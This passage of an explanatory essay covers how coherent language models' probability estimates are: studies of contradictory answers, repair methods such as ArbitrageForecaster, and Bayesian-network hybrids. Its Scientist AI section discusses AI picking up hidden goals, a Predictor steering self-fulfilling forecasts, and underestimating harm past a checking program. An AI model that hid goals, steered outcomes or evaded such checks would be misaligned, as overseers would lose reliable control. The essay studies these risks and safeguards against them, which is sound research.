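The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, the text a model generates before it answers. But those models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. Coherence barely correlated with the amount of reasoning (between −0.08 and 0.13). This is good evidence that ordinary variation in how much a model reasons makes little difference to its coherence, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same model were made to reason ten times as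 long, or not at all.

The samples are small. The mean gaps come from 90 problems and the persistent gaps from 57, and the models didn't all run at the same reasoning setting. On problems that used words instead of numbers, the "true" answer depends on the figures Potash had in mind for words like "usually", so a model's error there is partly due to interpreting those words differently. This doesn't affect the gaps, which only compare a model's answers with each other.

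### One model, two readouts

Developers have also begun to sell models whose output is a probability. Li and colleagues compared one of these, TypeSafe's Jev, with Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model, on 160 texts that each fit exactly one of three labels. For example, a passage may support a hypothesis, contradict it or leave it open. For each label, they asked both models whether it applied and, separately, whether it did not.

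The sum of Jev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For Qwen, the difference was 0.293 using its token probabilities and 0.122 using the probabilities it wrote as numbers. Jev's answers also vary slightly when the same question is repeated, but that variation would explain a difference of only about 0.013.

A model that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for this kind of error, so Jev might have looked coherent only because it was confident. To check, Li and colleagues kept only the cases where Jev gave a label a probability similar to the one from Qwen's token readout. In those cases, the average error was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.

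Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions. Its token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, and "yes" for both in only 4. When it stated numbers, it favoured "no" for both in 10 pairs and "yes" for both in 47. The token readout was worst on the label for a hypothesis that follows from the passage. On average, it gave 0.11 to that label applying and 0.42 to its not applying, though the two should sum to 1.

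Jev had a different weakness. When asked about the three labels one at a time, it gave each an average probability of 0.380. The three probabilities therefore added up to 1.14 on average, although exactly one label always applies and they should add up to 1. Jev's probabilities on multiple-choice questions always add up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers by 0.09 on average. Consistent probabilities for a claim and its negation are therefore weak evidence of coherence in general.

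These results come from one ordinary model with its reasoning switched off, and others may do better. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

### Success, failure and growing evidence

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop starting to sell online. They asked each model for the chance that the plan would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. They found 14 of the models optimistic and two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pessimistic.

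Cho and Koshiyama's score doesn't quite support those labels. It adds the percentages a model gives to success and to failure, then subtracts 100, so overrating failure raises the score just as much as overrating success does. A model that gives 70% to success and 15% to failure scores −15, which counts as pessimistic even though 15% is a low chance of failure. In a further analysis, they examine the two percentages separately and find that GPT-5.4-mini overstates both.

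The score is an adequate measure of incoherence. The two percentages added up to between 92 and 117 on average, depending on the model, and all 16 averages differed significantly from 100. The discrepancy arose when the models had to come up with a probability themselves. It vanished when a scenario stated the relevant probability, which the models repeated correctly.

Cho and Koshiyama gave five models two more tests in English. The first checks that a model never rates "A and B" as more probable than A. The models broke this rule in 0% to 10% of cases, but the test used only ten sets of events, so the differences between models mean little. In the second, called dose-response, the evidence in a scenario grows stronger in four steps, and the probability should move steadily in one direction. For example, a student's chance of passing should rise as the signs of good preparation accumulate.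 The models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of cases. The highest rate in other languages was 47%, for Gemini Flash 3 in Japanese.

That is a poor result, since a model whose answers fluctuated at random would move the wrong way about half the time. But the laws of probability require an exam candidate's chances to rise with each added detail only if the model agrees that the detail is good news, so some of these reversals may be disagreements about the evidence. The five models are also a generation or more behind the best ones of late 2026. There is less evidence on whether models revise their beliefs correctly than on whether their fixed beliefs agree with each other. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites work from 2026 that found updates inconsistent with Bayes' rule.

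### Do the answers show what a model believes?

Incoherent answers don't necessarily mean that a language model has contradictory beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar write that a model's responses "may or may not correspond to 'true' model beliefs". The answers may instead come from something coherent that the process of answering distorts. Zhu and Griffiths lean towards this explanation, since both of the theories they borrow from psychology start from coherent probabilities and attribute the error to a later step.

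Li and colleagues conclude that the incoherence is partly a property of the readout. The contrast between Qwen's readouts fits this view, since one might expect both to show the same contradictions if those were in Qwen's beliefs. The strongest evidence comes from Andrews and Sarkar, who also put all 14 stock questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt. Its incoherence almost disappeared, and the remainder was about as large as rounding would produce.

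But a model that sees all the questions together can adjust its numbers to add up, so this last result may reflect arithmetic rather than a coherent view of the stock. One could test this by giving the model overlapping sets of questions in separate conversations. If it has a coherent view, its answers to the shared questions should agree.

Training a raw text predictor to be a chat assistant also changes its contradictions a great deal. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 models before and after this training. The total for success and failure fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen models and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama models. It seems more likely that the training changed how the Llama models answer than that it gave them so many new opinions about exams and online shops. But some of the Llama models often failed to give a usable answer before this training, so the exact figures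 are uncertain.

The opposite view is that nothing more coherent lies behind the answers. Davidson's argument from the first section supports this view, since it implies that a system whose answers conflict too much has no beliefs for them to misreport. The way language models work also gives us reason to expect such conflicts. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that language models put probabilities on strings of words, and that these needn't respect what the words mean. In a language with just four sentences, "p", "not p", "q" and "p or not p", a model might give them probabilities of 1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2. These probabilities are coherent as a forecast of which sentence comes next, but absurd as a set of beliefs, because they give the tautology "p or not p" a probability of only 1/2.

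Asking the model for a number avoids the crudest form of this problem, but Dragonevskiy argues that a subtler form remains. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who always asserts some claim, and half from one who always denies it. The first writes formally 70% of the time, and the second 30%. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in an informal one. As with fragmented beliefs, a bettor can exploit the difference for a sure gain of 40 cents a ticket. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the model's predictions are already perfect.

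This model has arguably made no mistake, because formal style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's choice of style is no evidence about whether the claim is true. A model that simulates many authors well is the wrong tool for a user who wants a single reasoner with one opinion. The theorem covers only training to predict text, so we can't infer from it how much of the conflict remains in a chat assistant that has had further training.

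Dragonevskiy's own measurements, on models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, fit the argument fairly well. Answers to questions in one format were close to coherent, but bets that combined answers from different formats, or a claim with its negation, could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. In a 7-billion-parameter model, contradictions nearly vanished where the model was almost certain of nearly everything, so it was coherent partly in the way the dogmatist in the first section was.

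Potash's results count against the simplest form of the distortion view, in which the errors are only noise around coherent beliefs. Rewording the questions would then average the errors out, but it didn't for at least four of the seven models. However, the three wordings were close to synonyms, and all of them asked for a written number. A systematic distortion in how a model writes down probabilities would appear under all three wordings, as would a false belief.

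## Can an expressive system be made coherent?

A developer can try to make a language model's answers coherent, whether or not anything coherent underlies them. The developer can correct the answers before anyone sees them, train the model to contradict itself less, or have the language model describe a problem and a restricted model do the calculation.

### Correcting the answers

The simplest correction is scaling. If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to a claim and 0.2 to its negation, dividing both by their total of 1.1 gives 0.82 and 0.18. Scaling takes almost no computation, but unlike moving to the nearest coherent beliefs, it can make the answers less accurate. If the claim is true, scaling raises the total squared error from 0.05 to 0.066.

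Paleka and colleagues built a program, ArbitrageForecaster, that can apply the same idea to other rules. It takes a question, generates some related ones, and asks a forecasting model each of them separately. It then finds the coherent answers that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns the new answer to the original question. For a claim and its negation, this amounts to averaging in log-odds. If a model gives 0.6 to a train being late and 0.6 to it being on time, it has in effect given lateness both 0.6 and 0.4, so the corrected answer is 0.5.

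The corrected answers can still conflict, because the program corrects each one using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives a question a probability of 0.5, a rewording of it 0.6, and a rewording of that rewording 0.7. The program corrects the original question to about 0.55 and the first rewording to about 0.65. Running it again on its own output narrows the gap. Paleka and colleagues proved that if repeated rounds bring the answers to stable values strictly between 0 and 1, they no longer violate the rule that a question and its rewording should get the same probability. But one round for all ten of their rules takes 49 calls to a language model, and four nested rounds would take 49⁴, or about 5.8 million. They estimated the price at roughly $2,500 per question, even with a cheap model.

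They therefore tested only three rules, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table gives the profit a bettor could guarantee, in cents, before and after four rounds of correction on questions from news articles:

| Rule repaired | Profit on that rule | Average over all ten rules | Squared error of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 3.6 → 0.4 | 3.0 → 4.6 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
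| Rewording | 1.3 → 0.2 | 3.0 → 2.6 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Negation and rewording | 3.6 → 0.3 and 1.3 → 0.1 | 3.0 → 3.1 | 0.185 → 0.202 |
| Total probability | 1.5 → 0.7 | 3.0 → 1.7 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Each repair worked for the rule it targeted, but repairing negation made the model less coherent overall. The share of tests in which it broke the rule for "A and B" rose from 20% to 65%. This can happen when a model's probabilities for some claims and their negations are further from adding up to 1 than others. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to rain with a late train. It gives 0.4 to no rain, which is consistent, but only 0.2 to the claim that rain and a late train won't both happen, which implies 0.8 for both happening. The correction leaves rain at 0.6 and raises rain with a late train to 0.67, making it more probable than rain.

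Repairing negation also made the forecasts less accurate. This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which concerns the total error over all the answers involved, because ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a true claim and 0.4 to its negation, and the correction changes these to 0.79 and 0.21. The total squared error falls from 0.17 to 0.09, but the error on the original claim rises from 0.01 to 0.05. If a model handles negated questions worse than plain ones, averaging the two will tend to make its better answers less accurate.

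Repairing forecasts with the law of total probability gave the most promising results. The program gets a forecast for a related event, such as a strike, and combines it with the probabilities of a late train with and without the strike. The guaranteed profit fell on all ten rules, not just the repaired one. Forecasting error fell to 0.172 after one round and barely changed after that. Part of the benefit may come from considering the related events, so Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing the method with a model that reasons about the same events before answering. They conclude that none of the repairs reliably improved accuracy.

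#### Looking for better probabilities inside the model

Before a language model produces a word, it turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) looked for coherent probabilities in these embeddings instead of in the model's stated answers.

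They trained a second neural network to compress each embedding to ten numbers and then reconstruct it. They also required that flipping the sign of the first number, while keeping the other nine the same, produce the embedding of the opposite question. For "What is the probability of rolling a 5 on a 6-sided die?", the opposite question asks about rolling any other number. Log-odds also change sign for the opposite question, since a probability of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39 and a probability of 0.2 has log-odds of −1.39. So they read the first number as log-odds and converted it to a probability. They trained the network on 1,728 questions about dice and their opposites, without the correct answers.

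Here are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9b on 480 new pairs of questions:

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, scaled | 0.002 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| Linear formula fitted to the true probabilities | 0.854 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones, but no more accurate. The small differences in error between the first three rows could be due to chance. Scaling the stated answers worked just as well and needed no access to the model's internals. Scaling can't repair a pair that adds up to zero, and a single such pair among the 480 would produce about the 0.002 that remained.

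Zhu and colleagues suggest that models lose information when they put a probability into words. Their results only weakly support this, because the recovered probabilities correlated strongly with the stated ones (0.90). The sign-flipping requirement did matter, however, since without it the sum of each recovered pair differed from 1 by 0.346 on average.

The method could in principle pick up something other than probability, since anything that reverses between a question and its opposite, such as "greater than" and "less than", would satisfy the sign-flipping requirement. The requirement also doesn't determine which sign means "probable". Researchers can check the numbers against the true probabilities for dice, but not for the forecasts where such a method would be most useful. Zhu and colleagues leave other rules, such as Bayes' rule, to future work. They found that asking Gemma about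 an event and its opposite in one prompt, with room to reason first, improved both coherence and accuracy.

### Training for coherence

A developer could instead penalise contradictions during training. In *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari did this by fine-tuning language models on a limited set of facts together with logical rules, such as "if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal". The models became more consistent than those trained with earlier methods, and the improvement extended to similar facts they hadn't seen in training.

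Their penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a rule would be satisfied if truth values were drawn independently according to the model's probabilities. Probabilistic circuits, described earlier, make this fast to compute for suitable rules.

This tests logical consistency, which differs from coherence. Take the rule that exactly one of a claim and its negation is true. A model that gives each a probability of 0.5 is coherent, but if we draw the two truth values independently, they satisfy the rule only half the time, for a penalty of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 are incoherent, but they satisfy the rule with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, for a penalty of only 0.43 bits. The penalty reaches zero only when the model is certain. Rewarding certainty is reasonable for facts about albatrosses, but it would push a forecaster towards dogmatism.

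Paleka and colleagues suggest penalising the bettor's guaranteed profit instead, or training a model on its own corrected answers. A model could lower the penalty by answering 50% to every question, which satisfies the rules for negation, rewording and total probability. They propose training against an adversary that looks for the rules a model is most likely to break.

#### Scientist AI

LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a new kind of system, called Scientist AI, around this aim. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Oliver Richardson, a co-author, developed probabilistic dependency graphs with Halpern.

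The main component is the *Predictor*, a neural network that takes any two statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code and estimates the probability of one given the other. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world and conditioning on all the training data. This target is coherent because it is a single joint distribution. The Predictor, however, is expressive, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it "will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution".

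The training data separates facts from claims. If a newspaper predicts a strike, the data records that the newspaper made this prediction on a certain date, not that there will be a strike. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations are recorded as facts. The Predictor therefore has to explain what people write, which might include lies and boasts, without assuming it is true.

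A second component, the *Explainer*, proposes unobserved statements that might account for the Predictor's input. When someone makes a claim, these statements must include the claim itself. In the strike example, the Explainer proposes "there will be a strike". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.8 given the newspaper report, and gives a late train a probability of 1 with a strike and 0.7 without one. The system repeatedly samples whether there is a strike, using the 0.8 probability, looks up the probability of a late train each time, and averages the results, which approach 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94. If the Predictor's quick answer was 0.85, training should reduce the difference between the two numbers.

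Bengio and colleagues require the training objective to be zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and positive otherwise, but they don't give a formula for it. They describe training as removing inconsistencies, in the sense used for PDGs. Since measuring the inconsistency of a large PDG is intractable, a practical objective would have to check samples of related probabilities, and small samples can miss contradictions like the one about the three rival voters.

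Averaging doesn't guarantee coherence either, because the Explainer might propose a strike as the explanation for one question and bad weather for another, and the two averages could disagree. Potash tested existing language models and found that estimates built from a model's answers about a hidden cause were more accurate than its direct answers less than half the time. Nobody had trained those models to make the two agree, so a Scientist AI might do better.

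#### Why honesty might make a system safe

Bengio summed up the plan in an interview with 80,000 Hours: "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". He and his colleagues worry that AI systems pick up hidden goals from imitating people, or from training that rewards them for the effects of their answers. The Predictor's training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. They call a system trained this way *disinterested*.

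A separate program controls what happens to the Predictor's answers. Before releasing one, it has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. If the harm's probability would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, for instance, the log-odds would rise by 1.1, and a program with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

Coherence matters here because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm on many connected questions. Training would penalise any false estimate that conflicted with the Predictor's answers about rewordings, causes and consequences. An incoherent Predictor could more easily rate an action as safe in response to the program's query and as dangerous when an inspector worded the question differently.

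But some forecasts make themselves true, and then coherence doesn't determine the answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a marker on a number line that moves one step right with the probability the Predictor announces, provided this is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any announcement in that range is correct, so an accurate Predictor could still steer the marker. They propose a symmetry condition to prevent this. If relabelling future events leaves the prior and the past unchanged, it should also leave the Predictor's answers unchanged. In their example, this rules out steering the marker towards +10 from both sides, because the Predictor would have to steer equally towards −10. It doesn't rule out steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

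#### What the theorems cover

Some of the results concern a perfect Predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior satisfies the symmetry condition. They also show that the posterior would be safe to use behind the checking program, assuming that the total risk from all released answers stays below a limit. Many answers could together add too much risk, even if each adds an acceptable amount.

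For trained Predictors, they prove that unwarranted confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. The proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask it, which is most of what one would want to know. Their main safety theorem doesn't assume convergence and applies at every stage of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

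If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a thousand. If C is a million, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Nobody can currently calculate R or C.

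Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, about one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000 errors.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, but we can learn little from that number without it. A Predictor that had learned one false generalisation, such as "messages in a warm tone are harmless", might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be closer to 1% than to one in 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors follow common error patterns.

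One might also object that training routinely finds abilities that are extremely rare among random networks, such as writing French. The paper's reply is that writing French lowers the training loss, whereas nothing in the training it describes rewards being dangerous. Training could therefore make danger more likely only through an accidental correlation between danger and something it does reward. That is plausible, but the paper reports no experiments. It suggests searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses, which could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't confirm one.

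#### Other objections

Most writing consists of claims, so the Predictor will rarely see statements marked as facts outside science and mathematics. It might learn to treat "X is true" as "people say X". Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer makes the Predictor estimate the truth of every claim it processes, and that one underlying fact often explains what many people say more simply than a separate account of each person would. They present this as an assumption that needs testing.

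Another worry is that a Predictor might have knowledge that its answers don't reveal, a problem known as *eliciting latent knowledge*. In the proposed solution, the Explainer puts the reasoning into words, and the probabilities of those statements feed into the final answer, so a false explanation should produce detectable contradictions. The acknowledged limit is that this works only for knowledge the system can express in language.

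The approach would also be expensive. It doesn't start from an existing language model, so someone would have to relabel an enormous body of text and train a large network from scratch. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it requires changing only the training objective and the way the data is processed, but critics think the result could arrive too late to matter.

### Putting a restricted model inside

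A language model can also supply the contents of a Bayesian network and let ordinary software compute the answers. In the rain network, for example, the model could supply the probability of rain, 0.6, and the probability that the train is late, 0.9 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The software would then calculate that the probability of rain is 0.77 if the train is late. The software's answers are coherent whatever three probabilities the model supplies.

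Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models for the conditional probabilities in eighty published Bayesian networks, on subjects from healthcare to finance. The results were useful compared with random tables, uniform tables and probabilities taken from the models' next-token predictions.

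They also propose combining the model's estimates with data. In one standard method, the reasoner treats an estimate as a set of imagined observations. It might count the model's 0.9 as ten rainy days with nine late trains. If it then sees ten real rainy days with six late trains, its new estimate is 15/20, or 0.75.

*BIRD* (2024) has the language model do more of the work but requires less precise answers from it. The model lists factors relevant to a question and rates in coarse terms how they affect the outcome. The system then fits a Bayesian network to these ratings and uses it to calculate a probability. On direct estimation tasks, its probabilities were 30% better than the language model's own. It also beat step-by-step reasoning in words on decision tasks. Its variables are phrases in ordinary English, so a user can read them.

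A language model can go further and write a *probabilistic program*, which is code that generates possible worlds at random. The program might draw the weather, then whether there is a strike, then how late the train is. Software can then estimate probabilities by running the program many times, as with the simulated networks described earlier. Code can describe situations that a fixed table can't, such as a timetable with any number of trains. But the software again needs a great many runs when the observations are improbable, and if the model writes a new program for each question, the programs may not agree.

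### An old dispute about restricted languages

Artificial intelligence researchers argued about a similar division of labour long before language models existed. In *Expressiveness and Tractability in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1987), Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman considered simple languages for describing concepts, such as "a person all of whose children are doctors". A program using such a language must work out whether one description covers another. In one small language, the time this takes grows only with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding a way to restrict a relation, as in "children who are lawyers", makes the task intractable in the worst case unless P = NP. They concluded that designers should leave such features out so that users can rely on getting correct answers in time.

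Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil objected in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991) that leaving features out of the language doesn't remove the user's need for them. A doctor who can't define a disease in the permitted terms still has to reason about it, either in separate code or in their head, where the system's guarantees don't apply. The system's answers are fast and correct, but only for the part of the problem that the doctor managed to express. Doyle and Patil wanted representation systems judged by their overall usefulness, taking delays and errors into account. This is close to the later standard of bounded optimality.

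Later experience partly supported both sides. SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with more than 300,000 concepts, uses a restricted language in which reasoning takes polynomial time. Other projects use languages in which reasoning can take extremely long in the worst case, but well-designed software is usually fast enough in practice.

### Does the incoherence move into the translation?

When a language model fills in a Bayesian network, it takes the role of the user in Doyle and Patil's argument. It chooses the variables, supplies the numbers and translates questions into the network's terms, with no guarantee that it does any of this correctly.

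Choosing which probabilities to ask for can hide a contradiction. Suppose the developer draws the arrow from the train to the rain instead, and asks the same language model for the probability of a late train and the probabilities of rain given a late train and an on-time one. If the answers are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, this network is also coherent, but it gives a late train a probability of 0.50, while the first network gives it 0.70. The language model's six answers conflict, but each network uses only three of them, so neither reveals the conflict. A bettor with access to both networks could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the train is late for 50 cents from one and sell it to the other for 70 cents, for a sure gain of 20 cents.

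Translating the question can cause contradictions even with a single network. If a user mentions drizzle, the language model has to treat it as either rain or no rain, and the network then gives a late train a probability of 0.9 or 0.4. Two wordings of the same question could get answers that far apart, whereas a language model answering directly might have given 0.6 and 0.65.

Jev, the commercial model that Li and colleagues tested, has a small version of this problem. Its multiple-choice format guarantees coherence within each answer, but these answers still conflict with its yes-or-no answers.

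Other evidence suggests that a network removes some errors instead of just moving them. *BIRD*'s probabilities were more accurate than the language model's own, which wouldn't follow from coherence alone. In Potash's tests, models did worst on long chains of claims, where exact inference would help most. A network would also have corrected DeepSeek's error about the batteries, but only if the language model had identified the production line as relevant and included it.

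To separate the two effects, researchers could ask a system the same questions in several wordings, have it build or choose a new network each time, and compare how much its answers vary with how much the model's direct answers vary. A developer can also keep the numbers that a single network would leave out. If we record all six of the language model's answers about the rain and the train in a PDG, with equal confidence in each, the PDG's inconsistency is about 0.12 bits. This conflict is mild compared with Grok's 1.48 bits over guns and floomps, but either Bayesian network alone would not have shown it.
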